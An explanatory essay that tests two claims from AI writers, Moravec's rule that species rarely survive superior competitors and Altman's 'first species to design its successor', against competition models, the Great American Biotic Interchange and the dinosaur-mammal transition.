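# Has a dominant species ever given way to a superior rival, or built its own successor? The evidence from natural history and technology

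## Two claims about succession, and the terms needed to test them

In natural history, replacement occurs when a habitat, food supply or ecological role passes from one kind of organism to another. This has happened many times. Large mammals now graze and hunt where large dinosaurs once did, and modern humans live in the parts of Europe and western Asia where Neanderthals once lived. Machines also replace one another, as diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam locomotives on most railways. People who study these changes mostly want to know what caused them, especially whether the newcomer drove out the older group or moved in after something else had removed it.

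Popular accounts often describe such a change as one dominant species giving way to another. Dominance means holding the largest share of a resource, a habitat or an ecological role, so which group is dominant depends on the measure. Plants outweigh all animals, and bacteria outnumber them. Humans come first by other measures, such as the amount of land a single species has turned to its own use. An incumbent is whatever holds such a position when a rival appears. It can be a species, a technology or a whole clade (an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the mammals).

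Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this history because they wonder whether machines might one day take over the position humans hold. They often claim that species almost never survive meeting a superior competitor, and that humans would be the first species to design its own successor. Both claims are about the past, so evidence from natural history can bear on them whatever one expects of machines.

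### Where the claims come from

The best-known wording of the claim about superior competitors comes from *Robot*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University: "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors" (quoted in Joy, 2000). *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review for the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, dates the book to 1999. The sentence probably reached more people through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an April 2000 article in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

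In the passage that Joy quotes, Moravec supports this with the mammals of South America after a land bridge joined them to the north, and with a bracketed remark about the many species that humans have affected. That is thin support for a claim about frequency. "Almost never" implies a ratio, the number of species that survived such encounters over the number that had them, and one worked example supplies neither figure. Moravec (1993) had used natural history more cautiously in *The Age of Robots*, drawing a "loose parallel" between machines and evolving animals, in which industrial machinery without computers matched single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day matched the simpler invertebrates. Such a parallel can hold despite a few poor matches, so it is much harder to get wrong than a rule about which species survive.

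Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, makes the claim about designed successors in his blog post *The Merge*: "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants." The post is undated, but The Nation (2026) places it in 2017. By "descendants" Altman means the products of genetic enhancement and brain-computer links as well as software. He does not examine other species to show that none has already designed its own descendants. The post also makes a claim similar to Moravec's rule, that two species that want the same thing will come into conflict if only one of them can have it. That condition matters a great deal, as the arithmetic later on shows.

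Neither idea was new. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared, the *Press* newspaper of Christchurch published *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand. Butler asked what sort of creature would follow humans "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued, roughly, that machinery had developed far faster than animals or plants ever did, and that people kept and improved the useful machines, which affected machines as natural selection affects living things. He added that people were steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which would in time serve them as intellect had served humans.

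Butler signed the letter "Cellarius", and a printed copy survives among Darwin's papers in Cambridge. The reprint that the *Press* ran in December 1935 omits the line about successors, so it can't be used to check that line. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, cites the line from the first page of the 1863 letter.

Butler expected machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them well, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build the next ones. An ecologist would call this mutual dependence, in which more of one party means more of the other. Humans would lose their dominance but survive, perhaps in greater comfort. (Butler then urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.) His letter therefore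 separates losing dominance from dying out, two outcomes that Moravec's sentence combines.

A century after Butler, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke stated the idea more bluntly: "The tool we have invented is our successor." The line is from *Profiles of the Future*, which Clarke assembled in 1962 from essays for *Playboy* and later revised more than once; Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, transcribes it from the 1999 edition. Clarke did not claim the idea was original and named Butler's novel *Erewhon* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* among his predecessors. He also saw a precedent of sorts in nature, believing that the first tools had caused the ape-men who used them to evolve into humans. Altman's phrase "first species ever" rules out any precedent. The two men's claims differ mainly because Altman's is about design, and the ape-men did not use tools in order to produce *Homo sapiens*.

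### What a species can and cannot do

Strictly, a species in this position can neither fight back nor give way, because natural selection works on inherited differences between individuals. Individuals whose traits help them leave more offspring pass on more of their genes, and those traits spread. A robin that chases another bird out of a garden is protecting its own food and brood, not the future of robins as a whole. It will chase other robins at least as readily as it chases finches. A robin that sacrificed its brood for the good of robins everywhere would leave fewer young to inherit the habit.

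Giving way is likewise something that individual animals do. In biology, an animal yields when it gives up a contested resource without a fight to the end. By backing off from a stronger opponent, it avoids injury and can look for food elsewhere. Yielding in this sense doesn't determine whether a species survives, since a species can flourish for a million years while its members yield to one another every day, and can go extinct even if none of them ever yields.

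Some biologists hold that selection also operates among groups, or even among whole species, because some lineages split more often or die out less often than others. Even if they are right, a lineage with a low extinction rate did nothing to bring it about. Humans are unusual in that they can discuss the fate of their species, but here too the species does not act; people, firms and governments do. Altman's "we" calls for the same caution, because if anyone designs a successor to humanity, it will be some humans, and the rest may have had no say.

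An incumbent can keep out a better competitor simply because it was there first. Biologists call this advantage an incumbency effect. For example, full-grown trees shade the ground, so a newcomer's seedlings fail even if they would have outgrown those trees from an equal start. This effect is one of the main reasons to doubt that superior rivals nearly always win, and the standard mathematics of competition shows how large it can be.

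### When the better competitor wins

Competitive exclusion is the loss of one species because another uses the same limited resource more effectively. Ecologists usually introduce it with a pair of equations that go back to the work of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s and 1930s. For the incumbent the equation is

dN1/dt = r1·N1·(K1 − N1 − a12·N2)/K1

N1 is the number of incumbents, N2 is the number of rivals, and dN1/dt is the speed at which the number of incumbents changes. The growth rate r1 is how fast each incumbent adds to the population when there is plenty of room. The carrying capacity K1 is the number of incumbents the place can support without rivals. The competition coefficient a12 converts rivals into an equivalent number of incumbents. If it equals 1, one more rival takes as much room from the incumbents as one more incumbent would, and if it equals 0.5, it takes half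 as much. The bracket is the room left over, and the incumbents increase while it is positive and decline when it is negative. The rival has a matching equation with the labels swapped, so K2 is its carrying capacity and a21 measures how much room each incumbent takes from it.

Suppose the place can support 1,000 incumbents or 1,200 rivals. The rival is then the better competitor in the sense that the same place supports a fifth more of them. What happens when the two species meet depends on whether a few newcomers of either species can increase among a full population of the other. A few rivals arriving among 1,000 incumbents have room for K2 − a21·1,000 rivals. A few incumbents left among 1,200 rivals have room for K1 − a12·1,200 incumbents. In the table, the two coefficients are always equal, and each growth figure is a percentage of that species' fastest possible rate.

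| Both coefficients | A few rivals among 1,000 incumbents | A few incumbents among 1,200 rivals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grow at 17% | shrink at 20% | the rival excludes the incumbent |
| 0.5 | grow at 58% | grow at 40% | both persist, at about 533 incumbents and 933 rivals |
| 1.5 | shrink at 25% | shrink at 80% | whichever came first holds the place |

When both coefficients are 1, the two species are interchangeable consumers of one resource, and Moravec's rule holds exactly. The incumbents gradually die out even though they are only slightly worse at using that resource.

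A coefficient of 0.5 means that the two species overlap only in part. They might eat some of the same seeds, for example, while each also eats a food that the other leaves alone. Each individual then competes more with its own kind than with the other species, so both can persist. The incumbent loses almost half its numbers and its dominance by headcount, but it survives. Similarly, a watch does only part of a clock's job, and people still hang clocks on walls more than 160 years after Butler's letter suggested that watches might one day make clocks as extinct as the great prehistoric reptiles.

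With coefficients of 1.5, each species harms the other more than it harms itself. Plants can do this by poisoning the soil for others, and animals by carrying a disease that they themselves tolerate. A few rivals that land among an established population now die out, even if they are better competitors. The two species can balance at 640 incumbents and 240 rivals, but this balance is unstable, and a small push in either direction sends one species to zero. Being first is therefore an advantage, but a rival can still win if it comes in large numbers or just after a drought or an epidemic has thinned out the incumbents.

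The better competitor wins outright in one of the three cases. The three coefficients were chosen for convenience, so this proportion does not estimate how often that happens in nature. With these carrying capacities and equal coefficients, the rival excludes the incumbent when the coefficients are between about 0.83 and 1.2. Below that range the two species coexist, and above it the first to arrive keeps the other out. Only field and fossil evidence can show how often real pairs of species fall inside the range.

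The coefficients need not be equal. Suppose each rival takes up the room of only 0.5 incumbents, while each incumbent takes up the room of 1.5 rivals. The incumbent then wins from any starting point, although the place could support fewer incumbents than rivals. The rival is the "superior competitor" by carrying capacity, but the incumbent is superior by the damage each individual does to the other side. Calling the winner superior would make Moravec's sentence true by definition rather than a claim about the world. To test the rule, we have to measure superiority separately from the outcome. Moravec names some candidate measures, including metabolism and nervous systems.

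The equations hold the climate constant, let neither species evolve, and mix all individuals together in one space with no refuge, though real incumbents often have one. They show only that, even under conditions this simple, a better rival does not necessarily eliminate the incumbent.

### Questions to put to each case

When one group has replaced another, there are two possible explanations. In competitive displacement, the rival causes the replacement, and its arrival or spread comes before the incumbent's decline. In opportunistic replacement, the newcomer fills a position that something else, such as a change in climate or an asteroid, had already emptied. The two can look alike in the rock because both leave one group's fossils below the other's. To tell what happened, it helps to ask whether both groups used the same resource, whether contact came before the decline, and whether individuals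 resisted.

The question about resources comes first because there is no competition without a shared and limited resource. A newcomer can destroy an incumbent by eating or infecting it, but such a case is not evidence about superior competitors in Moravec's sense. It is hard to judge from fossils whether two animals shared a limited resource. Teeth and limb bones show what an animal could eat and how it moved, and similar teeth suggest similar food, but two animals with similar teeth may have fed at different hours or in different habitats.

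Timing can refute displacement more easily than it can prove it. If the incumbents were already gone or well into decline before the rival arrived, the rival did not start their decline. If the decline began after the rival arrived, the evidence is weaker, because another cause, such as a drought, may have begun around the same time. The speed of the decline also helps to test the claim. In the case with both coefficients at 1, if the incumbent's growth rate is 10% a year, the last few incumbents halve in number about every 35 years. Even if the rival's carrying capacity were only 1,001 against 1,000, the halving time would be about 7,000 years, which is brief by the standards of most fossil sequences. A decline that continues for millions of years after contact therefore needs some explanation beyond this simple, steady exclusion.

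Whether individuals resisted matters because people who use these cases as precedents tend to assume either that incumbents fight for their position or that they let it go, and only the behaviour of individuals can show which. Resistance has little to do with the cause, since animals defend food and territory in thriving species as well as in those about to vanish. For most extinct animals, there is no evidence of whether individuals resisted.

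All of this evidence is biased toward successful takeovers. A rival that arrives in small numbers and fails leaves almost no trace, while one that succeeds leaves bones or descendants across a continent. A simple count of the known cases would therefore overstate how often rivals displace incumbents, and make Moravec's "almost never" seem better supported than it is.

Altman's claim needs a different kind of test. "First species ever" denies that there has been even one earlier case, so a single good counterexample would sink it, while no number of failed searches could quite prove it. The difficulty is to decide what would count as a counterexample, and biology has no standard definition to borrow. A workable one is to call something an engineered successor if it meets four conditions:

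1. Its maker intended to make it.
2. Its maker designed its traits, as opposed to merely producing it.
3. It was more capable than its maker, by some measure that one can state.
4. It replaced its maker in a position that the maker had held.

Ordinary descent does not count as building a successor, because every species that gave rise to another did so unintentionally. Even parents who intend to have a child do not design its traits. A racehorse comes closer. Its breeder intended to produce it, chose its parents for speed, which is at least a weak form of design, and got an animal that easily outruns the breeder. But the horse has not displaced the breeder.

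Altman's sentence, read literally, requires only intention and design. A descendant might be no more capable than its designers and might live alongside them permanently. The worry that usually accompanies the sentence also requires the other two conditions, greater capability and replacement. A case from nature could meet some of these four conditions but not the rest.

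## South American mammals after the land bridge to North America

Moravec worked through only one example of his rule about superior competitors. In his account, South America was a continent of marsupials until the isthmus of Panama rose, and northern placental mammals then eliminated nearly all of them within "a few thousand years". Placental mammals, such as cats, horses and humans, carry their young in the womb until they are fairly well developed. Marsupials give birth much earlier, and the newborn does most of its growing on its mother's milk, often in a pouch. Palaeontologists call the exchange of animals between the two continents the Great American Biotic Interchange. Collectors have been digging up its fossils since the late eighteenth century, so there is plenty of evidence against which to check Moravec's account.

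### The mammals of an island continent

South America had little contact with other continents for more than 50 million years before the land bridge formed. Many of its mammals in that time were native ungulates, hoofed plant-eaters unlike any alive today. They included the notoungulates, some of them as heavy as a rhinoceros, and the litopterns, some of which looked a little like camels or horses. Another old group, the xenarthrans, included sloths, anteaters and armadillos, along with giant ground sloths and the armoured glyptodonts. Rodents and monkeys came later, from overseas. *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues, 2015) dates the arrival of rodents to about 41 million years ago and that of monkeys to about 26 million.

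All of these animals were placentals. Marsupials and their extinct relatives were a minority, at least by number of species. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) compiles fossil records of South American mammals from the past 65 million years, excluding bats and monkeys. Its groups total 1,751 species, including northern immigrants. Of these, 264 (15%) were marsupials or their relatives, and 477 were native ungulates.

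Marsupial relatives were far more prominent among the meat-eaters. The main mammalian predators were the sparassodonts, which were more closely related to marsupials than to placentals but were not strictly marsupials. *Diversity and disparity of sparassodonts (Metatheria)* sorts them into five family-level groups, with weights from under 1 kilogram to about 150. Some resembled foxes. *Thylacosmilus*, at nearly 120 kilograms, had long sabre teeth like those of the sabre-toothed cats, though it was not closely related to them. Sparassodonts shared the top of the food chain with large flightless terror birds and, in earlier times, with land crocodiles and giant snakes. Moravec's contest between marsupials and placentals could therefore apply to the predators, but hardly to the fauna as a whole.

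### Ten million years of crossings

This section covers the late Miocene (11.6 to 5.3 million years ago), the Pliocene (5.3 to 2.6 million) and the Pleistocene (2.6 million to about 12,000 years ago). Most estimates place the completion of the land bridge between 3.5 and 2.6 million years ago, near the end of the Pliocene.

Some mammals crossed between the Americas before the land bridge formed. Two kinds of ground sloth had reached Florida by 9 or 10 million years ago, presumably by swimming or drifting across straits. Members of the raccoon family appear in South America about 7.3 million years ago. Mouse-like cricetid rodents followed by about 5.5 million years ago, and peccaries, which look like small pigs, by 3.7 million. The last two dates come from Prevosti, Romano and colleagues (2021), in *New radiometric 40Ar–39Ar dates and faunistic analyses refine evolutionary dynamics*, who dated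 sediments on the Argentine coast by measuring argon in glassy fragments that meteorite impacts probably produced.

More mammals crossed once the land bridge was complete. Cats, dogs, deer, camels, horses and gomphotheres (relatives of elephants) went south. Ground sloths, armadillos, glyptodonts, relatives of the capybara and at least one notoungulate went north. *Dispersal of Pleistocene Equus (Family Equidae) into South America* lists four pulses of migration, the first about 2.5 million years ago and the last 125,000 years ago. It places the arrival of *Equus*, the genus of living horses, in the third pulse, about 1.0 to 0.8 million years ago.

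The exchange may have begun much earlier. In *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gathered crossing dates from 87 studies of animals and plants. They concluded that scattered crossings began 23 million years ago and became continuous from about 15 million years ago. The first date is doubtful, because when a study gave only an epoch for a crossing, the reviewers entered both boundaries of the epoch as dates. The Miocene began 23.03 million years ago, exactly the age of their oldest mammal and bird records. Even on the conservative reading, from the Florida sloths to the last pulse, the interchange lasted about ten million years.

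### Why more northern mammals settled in the south

Similar numbers of families moved each way at first, and the exchange became lopsided only in the Pleistocene. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, tested four explanations for the imbalance, more than one of which could be true. Northern genera might have crossed at a higher rate. They might have split into new genera faster after arriving than southern immigrants did in the north. Native South American mammals might have died out faster. Or the north might have had more genera to begin with, so that more crossed even though the rate was the same in both directions.

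The team used 19,878 fossil occurrences, each a record of a genus at a particular place and time. Of these, 16,859 came from North America and only 3,019 from South America, so the statistical models had to allow for uneven collecting. In the Pleistocene, for example, a North American genus yields 3.75 times as many fossil finds per million years as a South American one. The models estimated how fast genera crossed, arose and died out in each epoch. The team left out the last 126,000 years because the great extinction of large mammals near the end of that period would have distorted the rates. The table gives extinctions and crossings per genus per million years.

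| Epoch | Extinction of natives, South America | Extinction of natives, North America | Crossings southward | Crossings northward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Miocene | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Pliocene | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Pleistocene | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Mammals crossed at nearly the same rate in both directions, which rules out the first explanation. The second also has little support. In the Pleistocene, immigrants gave rise to new genera at similar rates, 0.32 in South America and 0.27 in North America. These estimates are very uncertain, however (the 95% ranges are 0.14 to 0.51 and 0.03 to 0.58), so a real difference is possible.

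The clear contrast is in Pliocene extinction, where the range is 0.24 to 0.40 for South American natives and 0.13 to 0.23 for North American natives. From the late Miocene to the Pliocene, the number of native genera fell by 52% in South America and by 25% in North America. By the Pleistocene, South America had half as many native genera as North America, so at equal crossing rates about twice as many genera moved south as north. The third and fourth explanations are both right, and the third largely accounts for the fourth.

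Some northern groups were also overrepresented among the mammals that moved south. Even-toed ungulates, such as deer and camels, supplied 21 genera to South America, about 10 more than expected from a random draw of the northern fauna. Carnivorans, the order of cats, dogs, weasels and raccoons, also supplied 21, about 6 more than expected. Northern rodents supplied fewer than expected, at least in the fossils found so far.

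The order of events in the table is the most important evidence on Moravec's claim. Native extinction in South America peaked in the Pliocene, when few northern genera had arrived. In the Pleistocene, the crossing rate rose about twentyfold and the number of immigrant genera in South America quadrupled, yet native extinction fell back to the North American level. If the newcomers had been driving the natives out, native extinction should have risen as more northern genera arrived.

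The analysis, however, treats the Pliocene as one block of 2.7 million years, which may include the first few hundred thousand years of the bridge. A burst of extinction just after contact would raise the average for the whole block, and if it removed all the vulnerable natives, we would expect low losses afterwards. Carrillo and colleagues acknowledge that their time blocks are too coarse to show when in the Pliocene the extinctions happened.

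The fossils also come mostly from the temperate south of the continent. One Argentine rock formation, the Ituzaingó, accounts for about half the sampled diversity of native mammals in the late Miocene, and an exceptionally rich site can make the next epoch look poorer than it was. The models correct for collecting effort, but they can't supply tropical fossils that nobody has found. This matters because southern animals did much better in the tropics. Immigrants from the south account for 10% of living mammal genera in North America without Central America, and for 37% with it. (In South America, descendants of northern immigrants make up 45% of the genera by the count that Carrillo and colleagues use, and more than half according to *In the Wake of Invasion*.)

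### Sparassodonts and the northern predators

The predators come closest to the contest Moravec described. Relatives of marsupials hunted in South America before placental carnivorans arrived from the north, and only the carnivorans are left. For much of the twentieth century, competition was a standard explanation for this outcome.

Newer work dates the decline much earlier. Tarquini and colleagues estimated how often sparassodont species arose and died out, and found that extinctions outpaced the appearance of new species from about 17 million years ago until the group died out. The first carnivorans reached South America some ten million years after the decline began, and the sparassodont extinction rate did not rise when they arrived. These carnivorans were relatives of the raccoon with a mixed diet, while the sparassodonts living at the time ate mostly meat. Cats, dogs and weasels, the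 likelier rivals, arrived only after the last sparassodont had died out.

The same team looked for a link between sparassodont losses and the number of species of carnivorans, terror birds or meat-eating opossums, and found none. For cats and dogs this adds little, because no statistical model can detect the effect of animals that had not arrived. The case against them rests on dates, and the margin is narrow. Carrillo and colleagues place the end of the sparassodonts between 4.5 and 3.3 million years ago, but the argon dates of Prevosti and colleagues bring it down to about 3 million, close to the completion of the bridge. The last known fossil of a group is rarely its last member, and the first fossil of an immigrant is rarely the first to arrive, so the two could have overlapped for a while without leaving a trace. Such an overlap might explain how the sparassodonts finally disappeared.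 It could not explain the preceding 14 million years of decline. (Whether any sparassodont ever fought a northern carnivoran over a carcass, no fossil shows.)

The sabre-toothed species look most like rivals, since they seem to have hunted in a similar way. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of the sabre-toothed cat *Smilodon* lived. For each fossil site, they used the temperatures of the warmest and coldest quarters of the year and the rainfall of the wettest and driest. They then calculated Schoener's D, which measures overlap from 0 (no shared conditions) to 1 (identical conditions).

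*Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon populator*, the more widespread cat in South America, lived in climates that were no more similar than expected by chance (D = 0.10). The climates of *Thylacosmilus* and *Smilodon fatalis* were more similar than expected by chance (D = 0.34), but all the *Thylacosmilus* fossils in the study are from Argentina, where nobody has found *Smilodon fatalis*, so the two probably never met.

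These figures come from 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus*, 10 of *Smilodon fatalis* and 6 of *Smilodon populator*, all dated to between 3.8 and 1.8 million years ago. A second run with 156 fossils from the past 5 million years gave similar results, though Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues warn that many of the dates are inaccurate and that their climate map is coarse. The climate was also changing throughout, so two predators that lived in the same valley a million years apart would still show a low overlap. Predators that did share a climate may have hunted different prey. The study is consistent with the case against competition, but most of the evidence for that case comes from the dates of arrival and decline.

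On present evidence, this was an opportunistic replacement. The carnivorans later became more diverse in South America than the sparassodonts had ever been, with a wider range of tooth shapes. By that measure they may well have been the superior predators, but that doesn't mean they drove the sparassodonts to extinction.

### Other suspects

Competition is more plausible among the plant-eaters, because native and northern herbivores certainly lived side by side. In *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited*, Domingo, Tomassini and colleagues (2020) studied their diets using carbon isotopes in more than 400 samples, nearly all from teeth, from the Pampas of central Argentina. Animals that eat trees, shrubs and cool-season grasses (C3 plants) have a lower proportion of heavy carbon in their teeth than animals that eat the grasses of warm, open country (C4 plants). Native rodents, notoungulates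 and ground sloths began eating more C4 plants around the end of the Miocene, as those grasses spread. Few northern animals had arrived by then, so pressure from them did not cause the change.

By the late Pleistocene, native and immigrant herbivores were feeding in the same places on partly different food. Notoungulates and ground sloths ate a mixture of C3 and C4 plants, deer kept to woodland plants, and horses, camels and gomphotheres had more varied diets. This looks like the case of partial overlap in the competition equations. *Two major ecological shifts shaped 60 million years of ungulate faunal evolution* supports this with evidence that large herbivores in the Americas became more evenly spread over ecological roles after the bridge formed. But we can't tell from the survivors' diets whether northern herbivores had already outcompeted some native ones. Carrillo and colleagues noted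 in a 2015 review that nobody had tested that idea rigorously.

Predation may also explain why northern ungulates did well in South America and native ones did badly. Native herbivores had not evolved alongside cats and dogs and may have been easy prey for them, while deer and camels had long lived with such predators in the north. Carrillo and colleagues consider this more plausible than competition. It fits the disproportionate number of carnivorans and even-toed ungulates among the immigrants, but it fits the extinction rates they report less well. The worst losses came in the Pliocene, before cats and dogs were common in South America, and native mammals fared no worse than North American ones after those predators became common.

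Many palaeontologists attribute the extinctions to changes in the climate and the land. The Andes rose fastest between 10 and 6 million years ago, altering the winds and rain. Between about 6 and 3 million years ago the continent became markedly drier, and grassland and scrub replaced much of the forest. Around 3 million years ago, the planet cooled as the ice ages approached. Domingo and colleagues think this cooling was probably the main trigger of the extinctions on the Pampas, partly because northern immigrants made up an insignificant share of the animal life there at the time.

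In a statistical analysis, Tarquini and colleagues found that new sparassodont species appeared more often when carbon dioxide levels were higher and certain prey groups were more diverse, and that extinctions increased when the variety of prey fell. They acknowledge that predator and prey might both have suffered from the same change in climate. They also suggest that sparassodonts, if they were like living marsupials, were vulnerable because mothers needed a steady food supply through a long period of nursing. Long nursing can't be the full explanation, because Prevosti and colleagues report that true marsupials on the Pampas became more diverse while the sparassodonts were dying out.

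The climate studies don't all agree either. Freitas-Oliveira and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that South American mammals died out more in warm phases, and that cold phases encouraged crossings. That would make cooling a cause of the immigration more than of the extinctions. A popular explanation for the crossings is that savannas spread across the tropics in cold periods and gave grazing animals a corridor to the south. In a 2015 review, Carrillo and colleagues doubt that the savannas were ever that extensive and suggest the Andes as an alternative route.

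A local catastrophe may also have contributed. About 3.3 million years ago, 37% of mammal genera and 53% of species disappeared from the Pampas, and the losses appear in the rock just above traces of a meteorite impact. Most of South America's Pliocene mammal fossils come from that region, so a disaster there could make the whole continent's extinction rate look higher than it was.

### How much of Moravec's example survives

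The usual account is correct in outline. The two continents were separate until a land bridge joined them, and northern mammals then spread more successfully than southern ones, measured by their share of genera. The sparassodonts died out, and placental carnivorans now fill their former roles as predators.

Moravec is largely wrong about which animals were involved. Most of South America's native mammals were placentals, so a notoungulate meeting a deer had no obvious reason to lack whatever advantage he saw in placental metabolism, reproduction or nervous systems. Opossums are marsupials, and they still live all over the continent.

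The extinctions also took far longer than the few thousand years that would fit the simplest equations of competitive exclusion. At the Pliocene rate, the highest that Carrillo and colleagues found in South America, only about one native genus in 600 would die out in 5,000 years. The sparassodonts took roughly 14 million years to die out.

The dates count against competitive displacement in the one group where marsupial relatives and placentals had similar roles. The cause of the plant-eaters' extinctions is an open question, and northern competitors or predators may have wiped out some natives that a drier climate had weakened. Astrapotheres, among the largest native herbivores, had died out by the end of the Miocene, before any big northern herbivore is securely known from the continent. Other native giants survived for more than two million years after the bridge formed. *Smilodon sabertooth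 bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* dates the extinction of the notoungulate *Toxodon*, the litoptern *Macrauchenia* and the ground sloth *Megatherium* to between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago, and leaves open whether human hunters, a changing climate or both were responsible. *Notiomastodon*, a gomphothere of northern descent, died out at about the same time.

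## Dinosaurs and mammals

The most famous change of dominance on land began 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck what is now the Yucatán coast of Mexico. Dinosaurs had been the largest plant-eaters and hunters on land, and mammals later took over most of those roles. Some birds, which are also dinosaurs, survived, but the non-avian dinosaurs, the animals most people mean by "dinosaurs", died out. They are the clearest candidate in the fossil record for a dominant group that lost its position even though no rival outcompeted it.

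### Side by side for 165 million years

Mammals are nearly as old as dinosaurs. *The origin and early evolution of metatherian mammals* places the origin of mammals and their closest extinct relatives in the Late Triassic, within about 20 million years of the mass extinction that ended the Permian period 252 million years ago. On that dating, mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 165 million years, two and a half times as long as they have lived without them. All of that time falls in the Mesozoic era, which comprises the Triassic, Jurassic and Cretaceous periods and ended with the impact.

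Most Mesozoic mammals weighed less than 1 kilogram, and the largest known weighed about 14 (Brocklehurst, Panciroli and colleagues, 2021, *Mammaliaform extinctions as a driver of the morphological radiation of Cenozoic mammals*). Fossils found since about 2000 show that they were more varied than the unspecialised creatures of the undergrowth palaeontologists had long pictured. *Patterns of mammalian jaw ecomorphological disparity during the Mesozoic/Cenozoic transition* lists a swimmer (*Castorocauda*), diggers, climbers and several gliders, some of them from the Jurassic. *Repenomamus*, a meat-eater the size of a badger, ate young dinosaurs.

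### What happened after the impact

The asteroid did not spare mammals. Halliday, Upchurch and Goswami (2016), in *Eutherians experienced elevated evolutionary rates in the immediate aftermath of the Cretaceous–Palaeogene*, mass extinction, estimated that fewer than ten lineages of placental mammals came through. (A few scientists blame volcanoes instead. Gerta Keller of Princeton told Science Media Centre Spain, for *A study indicates that dinosaurs were not in decline before the meteorite* (2025), that eruptions in India killed the dinosaurs and that the asteroid had struck 200,000 years earlier. Either way, the killer was not a competitor.)

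The best record of how the survivors recovered comes from Corral Bluffs, a line of eroded hills near Colorado Springs. In *Exceptional continental record of biotic recovery after the Cretaceous–Paleogene mass extinction*, Lyson, Miller and colleagues (2019) describe fossils of mammals, reptiles and plants found there from the first million years after the impact. They dated the layers using volcanic ash, pollen and reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. The largest mammals in the region weighed about 8 kilograms just before the extinction and about half a kilogram just after it. Within 100,000 years, the largest were almost as big as before the extinction, and the number of mammal species had doubled. The largest weighed about 25 kilograms by 300,000 years, more than any known mammal of the Mesozoic, and about 50 kilograms by 700,000 years.

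These increases coincided with warm spells and with new kinds of plants, including the first known members of the bean family, so better food probably helped. The fossils at this site also don't establish whether each larger species evolved there or migrated from elsewhere. Either way, mammals had become far larger in less than a million years, after staying small for more than 150 million years.

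Their anatomy also began to change faster. Halliday and colleagues put dates on a family tree of mammals from the Cretaceous and the Paleocene, the first ten million years after the impact, and counted the anatomical changes along its branches. In the five million years after the impact, changes accumulated at about three times the Cretaceous background rate. Few of these early mammals belonged to groups alive today. *Quantitative assessment of tarsal morphology illuminates locomotor behaviour in Palaeocene mammals* describes a range of "archaic" forms whose relationships to living orders are still unclear.

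Mammals stayed below a certain size while dinosaurs were alive and passed it soon after the dinosaurs died out. This is good but circumstantial evidence that dinosaurs had held mammals back. The palaeontologist David Jablonski cautions in *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) that a burst of new forms after an extinction implies, but does not prove, that other organisms had been keeping a group in check. Nor does a burst show which organisms had done so.

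### Dinosaurs or other mammals?

Brocklehurst and colleagues suspected that other mammals had held back the therians, the group that contains marsupials, placentals and all other descendants of their last common ancestor. Therians shared the Mesozoic with several older branches of the mammal family tree. One of these, the multituberculates, looked rather like rodents and outlived the dinosaurs by about 30 million years.

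The team measured how freely each group could produce new anatomy. They used tables in which earlier researchers had scored fossil species for hundreds of features of the skull, teeth and skeleton; the main one covers 126 species and 556 features. For every pair of species in a group, they worked out x, the amount of evolutionary change separating the two on the family tree, and D, how different the two animals actually were. They then fitted the curve

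D = Vmax·x/(k + x)

where k sets how soon the curve bends and Vmax is the level at which it flattens out. If a group is free to evolve in new directions, more change keeps producing more difference. If something confines the group, its members repeat the same few forms. A lineage that gains and loses the same tooth cusp ten times has changed twenty times and ended up with nothing new. A low plateau therefore indicates a confined group. To find out what counts as low, the team simulated evolution in which every group changed under the same rules.

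D for Mesozoic therians levelled off at 0.64, below the simulated range of 0.69 to 0.80. The extinct branches closest to them, which include the multituberculates, had a projected plateau of 0.93, and older branches had a projected plateau of 1.11. (D cannot exceed 1, so the last figure means only that the curve was still rising where the data ended.) All these groups lived among dinosaurs, but only the therians were limited in this way.

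A second dataset covers eutherians (placental mammals and their closest extinct relatives) from before and after the impact. The Paleogene, shown in the table, lasted from 66 to 23 million years ago.

| Eutherians | Plateau | Simulated range |
|---|---|---|
| Mesozoic | 0.72 | 0.77–0.83 |
| First 4.4 million years after the impact | 0.74 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Late Paleocene | 0.85 | 0.82–0.90 |
| Mesozoic, under 100 g | 0.62 | 0.81–0.89 |
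| Paleogene, under 100 g | 0.87 | 0.83–0.98 |
| Paleogene, 100 g to 5 kg | 0.80 | 0.87–0.94 |
| Paleogene, over 5 kg | 0.76 | 0.86–0.95 |

Two results suggest that dinosaurs were not the only constraint. Eutherians remained confined for more than four million years after the dinosaurs died out, and the smallest eutherians gained the most freedom. The smallest known adult non-avian dinosaur weighed about 400 grams, and ecosystem models suggest that dinosaurs, including young ones, hardly competed with animals under 100 grams. But Gemma Benevento, one of the team, points out in Oxford University Museum of Natural History's *Mammals in the time of dinosaurs held each other back* that most Mesozoic mammals were that small.

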